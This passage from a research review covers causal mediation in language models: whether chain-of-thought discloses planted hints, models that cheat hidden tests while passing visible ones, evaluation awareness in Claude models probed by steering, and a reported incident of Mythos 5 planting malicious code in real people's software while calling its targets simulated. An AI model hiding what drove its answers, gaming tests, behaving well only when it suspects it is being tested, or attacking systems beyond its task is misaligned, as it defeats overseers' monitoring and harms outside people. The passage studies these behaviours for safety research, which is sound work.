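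### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints toward wrong answers in 498 exam questions and gave them to 12 open models. Across 41,832 runs, models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in these cases acknowledged relying on the hint. The disclosure rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

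Models disclosed the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was presented as the answer the model had chosen in an earlier conversation.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as disclosure, because a model can mention a professor's opinion without admitting to relying on it. A second method, which accepted any matching keyword and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. It ranked Qwen3.5-27B first, at 98.9%, while Claude's judgements put the same model seventh, at 68.3%.

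In a rough keyword search, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A user who sees only the final answer is therefore much less likely to notice the hint's influence than a monitor that can read the reasoning.

A low disclosure rate doesn't show that the hint acted by the direct route. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) estimated the direct and indirect effects of planted hints, and found that the reasoning carried part of the effect even when it never mentioned the hint. Some of this indirect effect came from lowering the probability of the other options. A hint can lead a model to build a one-sided case for the hinted answer, and that case can cause the answer while omitting the reason the model made it.

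### When a written step affects the answer

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested individual steps. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put a mistake in one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was then wrong:

| Model | School mathematics | Exam questions | Harder reasoning puzzles |
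|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Jia and Mu conclude that written steps matter more when a task is hard for the model. The DeepSeek model, whose training focused on reasoning, fits this pattern less well. It followed fewer mistakes overall, and fewer on exam questions than on school mathematics.

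The columns are not directly comparable, because the mistakes in school mathematics were changed numbers or operations, while those in the other columns were misleading sentences. The kind of mistake can matter a great deal. In a harder arithmetic task, Gemma's error rate was 64.5% with changed numbers and 18.6% with misleading sentences. The exam questions give the best evidence for the role of difficulty, because they all had the same format and the same kinds of mistake. Gemma's error rate on them ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in a subject called "global facts".

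Automatic scoring also overstated the rate for the puzzles. In a random sample, human annotators put it at 24%, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The human figure was still higher than the rate for exam questions (15%) or school mathematics (0%).

The model keeps writing after the mistake, so it may redo the faulty step correctly and rely on the new version. Its answer can therefore depend on the written reasoning even when the error rate is low.

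Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used activation patching for a stricter test. Their puzzles contain facts about invented names, in the form "the r of X is Y", and the model has to chain between two and six of them. For each step, the test works as follows:

1. Change one fact in the prompt so that the step leads to a different name.
2. Run the model on the changed prompt and save its activations at the words where it states that name.
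3. Run the original prompt up to the same step and patch in the saved activations.
4. Let the model finish, and check whether it gives the answer that the new name implies.

With Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of patches produced the predicted answer, compared with 11.3% when the researchers patched a random position. Patching the fact in the prompt produced that answer 83% of the time, so the stated steps carried most of the effect that this method could detect.

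Editing the name in the text rather than patching it produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time. The gap between the two methods was largest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for puzzles with two facts and 6.6 points for those with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane recommend treating scores from text editing as upper bounds. Part of the gap may come from the patching method, which changes one layer at a time and cuts names short when their lengths differ.

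The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its stated steps as the puzzles grew longer. Its patching score fell from 68.4% with two facts to 29.7% with six. This seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's result, but they counted any wrong answer as following the mistake, while Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane required the specific answer that the changed step implies. A struggling model can easily give a wrong answer without working out that implication.

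Text editing can also understate the effect of reasoning when the model would never write the edited sentence itself. *Thought Branches* examined scenarios in which a model might blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models and sentences the same model had written in other contexts all had effects close to zero, and the model often ignored them or quickly returned to its earlier plan. Replacements that the model generated at that point in its reasoning changed its plans more often. In the lookup puzzle, the model may have followed the edited name so readily because it looked ordinary.

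Unnatural edits are still informative if the danger comes from text the model didn't write. Jia and Mu point out that models increasingly continue from such text, such as search results or another agent's notes, and an attacker could plant a false step there.

### The text is not the whole mediator

As a model writes each word of its reasoning, it computes and stores internal states for that word. Those states depend on everything before it, including the prompt. When the model answers, it reads these states as well as the states of the prompt. The graph therefore has a third route:

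prompt → internal states at the reasoning words → answer

A model's internal states for the same sentence can differ depending on the prompt. In the hint example, the states for a sentence of reasoning about option C might carry the expert's preference for B, even if the wording doesn't change.

Whether this route is direct or indirect depends on how we define the mediator. If the mediator is the text a person reads, the route is direct because it bypasses that text. But a common way to block the direct route is to stop the answer from attending to the prompt. This leaves the states of the reasoning words untouched, so researchers who use this method count the third route as part of the reasoning.

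Swapping text doesn't isolate the text's effect from this route either. If a researcher places old reasoning after a new prompt, the model recomputes its internal states for that reasoning under the new prompt, so the direct effect includes anything those states transmit.

Jia and colleagues measured how much the answer's probabilities shifted when they blocked access to either the prompt or the reasoning. They compared Qwen3-8B, which disclosed hints in 89.4% of the cases where a hint changed its answer, with a DeepSeek model that did so in 54.3%. They expected blocking the reasoning to affect Qwen3-8B more, but it affected the DeepSeek model more. They therefore relied mainly on gradients, which measure how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in the prompt and the reasoning. Gradients ranked the two models as expected, but they may not predict the effect of a large change, such as removing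 a hint.

### The problem with studying only correct answers

Researchers often exclude questions that a model got wrong. This can bias the results, because whether the model used its reasoning affects whether its answer is correct.

Suppose a model uses its reasoning on half of 100 questions. On half of them it also has a shortcut, such as having memorised the answer, and the two are unrelated. It answers correctly if it has either one:

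| | Shortcut | No shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Uses reasoning | 25 correct | 25 correct |
| Doesn't use reasoning | 25 correct | 25 wrong |

The model uses its reasoning on 50% of all questions, but on 67% (50 of 75) of those it answers correctly. The percentage is higher among correct answers because the model didn't use its reasoning on any of the questions it got wrong.

Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give the general formula. Let F be 1 if a run passes the test of dependence and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the original answer is correct. The rate among correct answers minus the rate among all answers is:

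Cov(F, C) / P(C = 1)

In the example, this is 0.125 / 0.75, or about 17 percentage points.

Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems, for which a program could compute the right answer after any change. They changed an intermediate value and counted a run as a pass if the model gave the new correct answer. These are the results for 1,000 problems with GLM-5.3:

| | Original answer correct | Original answer wrong |
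|---|---|---|
| Passes after the change | 299 | 208 |
| Fails after the change | 216 | 277 |

The pass rate was 50.7% for all problems and 58.1% for those the model originally got right. The three other models that made mistakes also had higher pass rates on the problems they originally got right than on all problems, by 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the two smaller gaps could be due to chance.

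The experiment changed the problem itself, not reasoning that the model had already written. A pass therefore partly measures skill at arithmetic, so it is probably related to the original answer. Pan and Pan detected no use of shortcuts in the main runs, so the mechanism in the example above probably doesn't explain the gap. Differences in the number of operations per problem accounted for 42.8% of the gap, and the rest is unexplained.

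The size and direction of the bias depend on the measure. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) found only weak or inconsistent links between correctness and their measure of unfaithful reasoning. If the covariance is close to zero, excluding wrong answers changes little.

Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly. They argue that this biases every level of difficulty in the same direction, so the comparison between levels is still valid. But they discarded a larger share of the hard questions, so the bias could be larger for those questions and account for part of the trend. Young's study also selects cases by their outcome, because it checks for disclosure only when the answer switched. It therefore leaves out hints that made a wrong answer more likely without changing the model's choice.

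### Training the direct route to be weaker

Jia and colleagues tried to make models rely more on their reasoning by changing how they learn from rewards. Their most consistent method lets only the reasoning words contribute directly to weight updates. In the program-repair task, the models still cheated, passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. But their reasoning now usually contained the list of expected outputs, so a monitor could have caught the cheating.

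The benefit carried over to a kind of shortcut that was absent from training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on problems with wrong hints. It followed the hints about as often as a model with ordinary training. When it followed them, its reasoning reflected the hint in some form about 90% of the time, while ordinary training made such signs less common.

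CASE, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, combines training with a restriction on attention. The training uses four kinds of example:

- a question with sound reasoning and the correct answer;
- the same question with reasoning for a wrong answer, which the model must then give;
- the question with a misleading hint, followed by the original reasoning and the correct answer;
- the original reasoning and the correct answer without the question.

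The model learns to write reasoning only from the first kind, and it learns from the others to answer according to the reasoning it is given. When the model answers new questions, CASE also blocks attention from the answer to the question, but not to the answer options.

Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They combined the results of four tests into one score, which was on average 37% higher than that of the best competing method in each setting. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 74.88% against 74.80%. On the easy science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's results show how much each part contributed:

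| Version | Accuracy | Answers changed by replacing reasoning with dots | Answers changed by changing the question | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.2% | 4.2% | 35.8% | 0.165 |
| Training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 23.0% | 0.217 |
| Restricted attention only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 1.8% | 0.627 |
| Both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 0.2% | 0.646 |

Training alone weakened the direct route, but most of the improvement came from restricting attention. Part of that improvement follows from how the test works. If the model can't attend to the question when it writes the answer, and the researcher replaces the reasoning with dots, the model has little information besides the answer options, so its answer will often change.

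The results were less favourable on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions. The model needs to know which statement to judge, so CASE hid only 80% of the question's words. After CASE, changing the question while keeping the reasoning altered 48.0% of Llama's answers, up from 38.2%. The figure also rose for Qwen3-8B, from 19.8% to 36.6%, but fell for the DeepSeek model, from 22.4% to 17.8%.

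With Llama, the researchers also varied how much of the question they hid. When they hid none of it, 22.6% of answers changed. When they hid all of it, so that the answer could not attend to the question at all, 65.0% changed. Unless the answers had become more random, the new question must have affected them through the internal states of the reasoning words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their restriction leaves information about the question in these states. They attribute the StrategyQA result to the difficulty of judging a statement that the model can no longer attend to.

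The four tests measure whether answers depend on reasoning, but not whether the reasoning discloses what influenced it. A model trained with CASE could still respond to a hint by writing a plausible argument for the hinted answer. The answer would then depend on the argument, as intended, but a monitor would have no more reason to suspect the hint than before.

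## Safety tests: does good behaviour depend on recognising the test?

Developers test new models in invented scenarios that tempt them to misbehave. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the model's test results, describes a scenario in which the model has been passing a company's proprietary techniques to students. Emails mention a coming compliance scan and a maintenance window in which the model could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete it. Perhaps it would never destroy evidence, or perhaps it refused only because the situation looked too much like a test.

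The features of a scenario (A) can affect the model's behaviour (Y) directly, for example when the model refuses to delete evidence because doing so is wrong. They can also affect the model's internal representation of being tested (M), which may then affect its behaviour. Let a be the test and a' a real job with the same temptation. The developer observes Y(a) but wants to know Y(a, M(a')), the behaviour in the test if M had the value it would have in the real job. The difference, Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), is the total indirect effect through test recognition.

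Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't, and the suspicion causes the whole difference. It suspects a test in 90% of test runs and in 40% of real jobs with the same temptation. It would therefore misbehave in 3.8% of test runs and 12.8% of those real jobs. If the developer removed all suspicion from the test, the test rate would rise to 20%, which is higher than the real rate.

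A model might well suspect a test during a real job if it had a convenient chance to destroy evidence. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment, such as unconvincing emails. They point out that the first kind would also arise in deployment if the tasks were the same. The developer therefore wants to remove only the second kind.

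### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's researchers tried to block the path through M by steering, as in the hiring studies. They chose 14 directions in the model's activations that they suspected represented tests or fiction. They found four by taking pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracting one prompt's activations from the other's. The other ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many directions, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. Four of these features, including one for fake or suspicious content, became more active on safety tests as training went on.

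The researchers then reran the tests, steering against one direction at a time at every word:

| Test | Said it was a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

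In the invented temptation scenarios, steering against any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often. For most directions, the rate of misaligned actions stayed at zero or rose to between 1% and 5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Without steering, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios and in over 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

As a control, the researchers steered against ten random features at the same strength as the ten chosen ones. This reduced talk of testing less than steering against the chosen features did, and it produced no misaligned actions, so a disturbance of that size doesn't cause misbehaviour by itself. The control is weaker for the four directions from prompt pairs, because the researchers didn't match their strength to that of the random features. The 8–9% figure probably overstates that direction's effect, because it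 is the best result out of 14 tries on 100 prompts.

In the scenario with the compliance scan, steering led the model to do its routine work and then delete the files. Its original refusal hadn't mentioned a test, which suggests that unspoken recognition of the test may have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without any discussion, which is unusual for unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

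Damaged reasoning is a less convincing explanation for another case, from a set of long conversations run by a second model. Steering against the feature for fake content led Claude to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use", while stating that this broke company policy. In these conversations, steering mostly made Claude go along with harmful instructions, but didn't make it pursue harmful aims of its own.

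The researchers also steered a version of Sonnet 4.5 from earlier in training, and its misbehaviour rose more. They conclude that test recognition probably explains some of the improvement in the model's behaviour during training, but that the model also improved for other reasons.

Steering shows what effect a direction can have, which may differ from its effect in an ordinary run. The researchers therefore ran the earlier version without steering, ten times on each of the 100 prompts. Among the runs that never mentioned a test, the activity of the four features predicted misaligned behaviour only weakly, so the features explain little of why the model's behaviour varies from run to run.

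### Later Claude models

Some of the dependence on test recognition may have come from training, since Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios very similar to the 100 invented temptations. Anthropic did not train a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, on such scenarios, and steering that model against test recognition had little effect on its misaligned behaviour.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic steered against four directions and used unrelated prompt pairs as controls, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Steering against one direction, which contrasts being tested with having a conversation, moderately increased misaligned behaviour in the long conversations. The largest increases were in cooperation with users' misuse and with harmful instructions from the company deploying the model. In tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misaligned behaviour stayed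 near zero.

Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase. The first is that Opus 4.6 may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than the tests suggest. The second is that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would run the same check on a real request. If so, steering removes a protection that would still work after release.

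The near-zero results are also hard to interpret because steering didn't fully block the path through test recognition. Anthropic used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to check whether the model recognised the blackmail test without saying so. Steering almost eliminated statements about being tested, but the oracle still found signs of recognition in a fairly large share of runs.

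Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, followed the same pattern as Opus 4.6. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, steering increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6. Writing later about Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said that test recognition had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects".

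Researchers can also steer in the opposite direction. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on work at Apollo Research, Hobbhahn (2025) described results in which removing test recognition increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced that behaviour.

### A model whose deployment behaviour is known

None of these experiments can be checked, because nobody knows how Claude would behave if the same temptations arose in real use. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a model whose behaviour in real use is known. They chose the harmless habit of writing type hints, which are notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds.

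The training had two steps:

1. The model read documents about itself. Some said that it writes type hints when tested but not when deployed. Others said that it recognises a certain cue, which always means that it is being tested.
2. The researchers then trained it to write type hints in test settings, by having it generate answers and learn from the ones that showed the habit.

The finished model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment. When the researchers steered it toward deployment, it behaved as it would in deployment, even with the test cue present. They had taken the steering vector from the original model, before either training step, so the vector could not have captured the new habit directly and must have worked through something the model already represented.

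This is good evidence that steering can block the route. It is weaker evidence about safety tests, because type hints have nothing to do with ethics. If a steering vector also weakened a model's moral restraint, an experiment on type hints wouldn't reveal it. In a blackmail test, the model would misbehave more, and researchers might wrongly attribute the increase to the model no longer recognising the test.

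The method may also need adjusting for each model. Anthropic used prompts from Hua and colleagues to make two of its four directions for Opus 4.6, and both had much smaller effects than the direction that contrasts testing with conversation.

### Several kinds of suspicion

A model that suspects a test may suspect different kinds of test. For example, it might write in its reasoning that the user is testing its ability to follow instructions, or testing its boundaries. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) compares the two in Qwen3-32B, an open model, on prompts from a safety benchmark. The model complied with the request 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it suspected a test of capability than when it suspected a test of safety. The size of the gap depended on how the researchers steered the model.

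To check whether suspicion affected compliance, they inserted one kind of suspicion or the other at the start of the reasoning in runs that originally had none. Ten of the 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction.

Averaging over both kinds of suspicion can hide their effects. Suppose a model suspects a capability test in 50 of 100 runs and complies in 70% of them. In the other 50, it suspects a safety test and complies in 30%. Without suspicion, it would comply in 50% of runs of either kind. Suspicion therefore raises compliance by 20 points in the first group and lowers it by 20 points in the second. These changes cancel in the average, so overall compliance stays at 50% when steering removes all suspicion.

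Partial steering can also mislead, because two interventions that each halve test recognition can move compliance in opposite directions. In this example, removing only the suspicion of a capability test lowers compliance to 40%, and removing only the suspicion of a safety test raises it to 60%.

A model may also conclude that a scenario is fictional and has no real consequences, whether or not anyone is testing it. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, tried to steer only the suspicion of a test, but also changed the belief that the scenario was fictional. In QwQ-32B, for example, steering against the suspicion reduced the share of answers that expressed it from 17.7% to 0.8%, and the share that recognised a fictional scenario from 32.0% to 7.3%. Steering toward test recognition made models carry out more harmful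 requests in obviously hypothetical settings. In realistic settings, the effect depended on the model. Steering Qwen3-32B away from test recognition doubled the number of harmful tasks it carried out.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that believing a scenario is fictional can make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test and found that the model often used invalid reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated.

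This belief may not have caused the attacks. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Its talk of simulation may have been an excuse, much as a planted hint can lead a model to write a one-sided argument for an answer. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated.

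### What steering changes

The behaviour a developer wants to know and the behaviour that steering produces are:

Wanted: Y(a, M(a'))
Steered: Y(a, M(a) − αv)

Here v is the steering direction and α is the steering strength. The first expression sets the representation to its deployment value, while the second subtracts a fixed amount from its test value.

Subtracting the same amount in every scenario can overcorrect some and undercorrect others. Suppose an activation's position along v would be 3 in a real job, and the researchers subtract 4. In a test where the position was 5, it falls to 1, so the model represents the test as less test-like than a real job. In a more obvious test where it was 8, it falls to 4, which is still too high.

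For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers adjusted the steering strength by trial and error, looking for the largest effects that didn't seriously damage the model's output. For Opus 4.6, they used roughly the highest strength that kept strange outputs rare. They didn't try to match the deployment value in either case, so the resulting rates are not forecasts of how often the model will misbehave after release, though both methods are sensible ways to look for hidden misbehaviour.

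Researchers also cannot choose the strength by watching how often the model mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that six open models all represented the difference between test prompts and ordinary conversation, but how test-like a prompt looked internally barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation was always below 0.19 and, for four of the six models, no higher than a random direction could produce. Similarly, IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Opus 4.6 identified tests 80% of the time in AISI's experiments but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

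The direction may also affect behaviour through a path other than test recognition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tried four of Anthropic's steering strategies on Kimi-K2.5, an open model. Only the contrast between fiction and reality changed test recognition, and it also changed harmfulness. A new strategy could raise or lower recognition, but harmfulness fell at every strength, so recognition alone can't explain the drop.

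Anthropic thinks such mixing of testing and ethics is less likely for Sonnet 4.5, because its prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features it chose don't seem to represent ethics. But Anthropic can't rule it out. The random features don't settle the question either, because a random direction is unlikely to contain that mixture.

Activation patching would come closer to the nested counterfactual. A researcher would run the model on a real job, save its position along v, and set it to that position during the test. This requires pairs of real and simulated jobs that match in everything else. Souly and colleagues made similar pairs by summarising real coding sessions at AISI and having a model act out the same tasks in a simulated environment. The best model they tested could tell the simulated sessions from the real ones only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

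But those were ordinary coding tasks. Real jobs in which a model has a chance to sabotage research or blackmail someone are rare or don't yet exist, so developers have to estimate M(a') for these cases.

### When almost every run raises the possibility of a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In Souly and colleagues' earlier tests, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first. The scenarios may differ, so the figures don't measure a trend precisely.

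When the model suspects a test in 96% of runs, researchers can learn little by comparing runs with and without suspicion. Only 40 runs in 1,000 would lack it, and these might come from the mildest scenarios. The job-search study needed every combination of treatment and mediator to have some chance of occurring, and here one combination almost never occurs. Anthropic had already met this problem with Sonnet 4.5. The final version produced too few runs that didn't mention a test, so Anthropic studied ordinary runs from the earlier version.

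The 96% also measures only how often the suspicion occurs. A model could raise the possibility every time and still behave the same. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card. In 43% of the long test conversations, Anthropic's automated judge found internal signs that test recognition had shaped a specific choice. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

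The answer matters for judging whether models are improving. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers examined the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether better training or test recognition explains the difference. Separating the two explanations requires intervening on the models' activations, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need enough access to do this themselves.

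## Which assumptions fail inside a neural network

A researcher who can intervene on a model's activations avoids most of the difficulties of the job-search study. The researcher knows every equation in the network and can repeat a run exactly or set any activation to any value. Hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome don't matter, because the researcher sets the mediator directly and holds the input fixed. The cross-world assumption isn't needed either, because the researcher can carry out the runs that are impossible with people.

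Computing a nested counterfactual is therefore the easy part. It is harder to establish that its value describes how the network normally works.

### The residual stream as a recanting witness

Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that every attention head in a transformer has a recanting witness. The witness is the residual stream just before the head, which lies both on paths through the head and on paths that bypass it. By Avin and colleagues' theorem, ordinary experiments could not determine the effect of the paths through the head, though this does not mean that the head's contribution is unknowable.

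But the theorem concerns units that researchers can observe under only one treatment. For any pair of prompts, four runs of the network give the pure indirect effect, the total indirect effect and the interaction exactly: one run on each prompt and one patched run in each direction.

The residual stream makes a head's effect depend on what the rest of the network is doing. In GPT-2 small, for example, removing one S-inhibition head halves the harm from each of the two negative name movers. Medicine has similar cases. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study of the stomach bacterium *H. pylori* in which drinking alcohol made infection more likely in younger people and less likely in older ones. Alcohol's effect can be known, but a doctor has to say which age group it applies to. Similarly, a head's effect can be identified, but a patching result has to be reported with its prompts and the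 direction of the patch so that readers can interpret it.

### Activations that no input produces

A researcher can set an activation to a value that the network would never produce by itself. Training shapes how a network responds to the activations that occur during training, so its response to other values may be weak evidence of how it normally operates.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that ordinary patching can easily produce such values. Suppose two neurons' activations for some class of inputs always fall within a circle of radius 1, and that one input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Combining the first neuron's value from the first input with the second neuron's value from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. With enough patches, this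 happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the neuron axes.

They also tested three common methods on real networks: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping parts of activations that a training procedure selected. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution. Averages can cause the same problem. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that replacing a head's output with its average over many prompts, as Wang and colleagues did in GPT-2, inserts a value that no input produces.

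An unnatural activation is harmless if later layers are unaffected by what is unusual about it. For example, if they use only the sign of a number, changing it from 3 to 0.1 makes no difference. Whether an intervention is harmless also depends on the claim it is meant to support, because a change that doesn't affect the output may still alter the layers in between.

Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a tiny network that assigns an input to class A if its three hidden units sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. They patch the B activations by adding the difference between the class averages, then test whether the network assigns the results to class A.

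| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The patch seems to work both times, but in the first patched run the network chooses A only through unit 3, which is off in every natural run. When the researchers moved that patched activation to the nearest blend of the two natural A activations, unit 3 switched off and the network no longer chose A.

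The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, unit 3 also contributes to a third class, C. If another part of the network sends a signal of 0.8 to C, the patched run's output switches from A to C, although no natural run would output C with the same signal. A steering vector tested on one set of prompts could have similar side effects on others. The edit to the race direction that raised acceptance rates for both groups in Gemma-3 12B may be an example.

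Grant and colleagues propose a partial remedy for methods that learn which part of an activation to swap. During training, they penalise the distance between each swapped activation and the average natural activation that represents the same thing. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In an artificial task, the penalty cut a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. They warn that this makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out, and they have no general method for recognising harmful cases.

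The problem also affects nested counterfactuals whose parts are all natural. Y(a, M(a')) combines a mediator value from one prompt with everything else from another, and perhaps no single prompt would produce both. Using similar prompts reduces this risk, but in GPT-2 it also hid the induction heads. Grant and colleagues still think many practical projects can manage by testing their interventions on enough varied cases.

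### Choosing the variables

In the job-search study, nobody had to discover that employment was a variable. A layer of a language model, by contrast, is a list of thousands of numbers, and the researcher has to decide how to divide it up. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of interpretability research, compare the main options:

| Variable | Main advantage | Main drawback |
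|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | There are few to test | All the information passes through it, so it doesn't isolate a concept |
| Attention head | There are few enough to test each one | One head may do several jobs, and other heads may compensate for its loss |
| Neuron | It is a small, ready-made part of the network | It may respond to several unrelated things |
| Direction or subspace chosen using labelled examples | It can capture a concept spread over many neurons | The search may find something the network doesn't use |
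| Sparse autoencoder feature | It needs no prior hypothesis and is often easy to read | The features reproduce the activations imperfectly, and nobody knows the correct list |

A researcher can also look for the wrong concept. Mueller and colleagues describe a network that learned to play the board game Othello. Researchers first looked for a representation of which squares held black pieces and which held white. Later work found that the network instead represents which pieces belong to the player whose turn it is, so the representation switches after every move.

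A variable may also need more than one direction. Some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional space, so no single direction captures them. Swapping only one of the two coordinates can produce a point off the circle, as in Grant and colleagues' proof.

Researchers moved away from neurons because most of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons in overlapping patterns. In a 2023 OpenAI project, only about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

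Cammarata, who started that project, now thinks that most neurons are understandable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata's essay from October 2026, counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. By this count, about 90% in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Jobs that look unrelated often developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job.

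Other evidence also suggests this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace circuits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

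One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that adds the name "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote one of the Gospels. The neuron seems to do two unrelated jobs if we look at the edges into it, but only one if we look at the edges out of it. An automatic description of what activates the neuron didn't mention "John".

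How many neurons a model needs is a separate question. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also found that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on added error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. Even if each neuron is readable, an explanation of a large model's behaviour could therefore involve a great many of them.

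These findings make the choice of variables less arbitrary, because researchers who study neurons at least start from the same list. We learn less from them about the directions that researchers steered in the hiring and safety-test cases. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If this is right, a direction for race or test recognition in the stream could still overlap with other concepts even if every neuron were easy to interpret.

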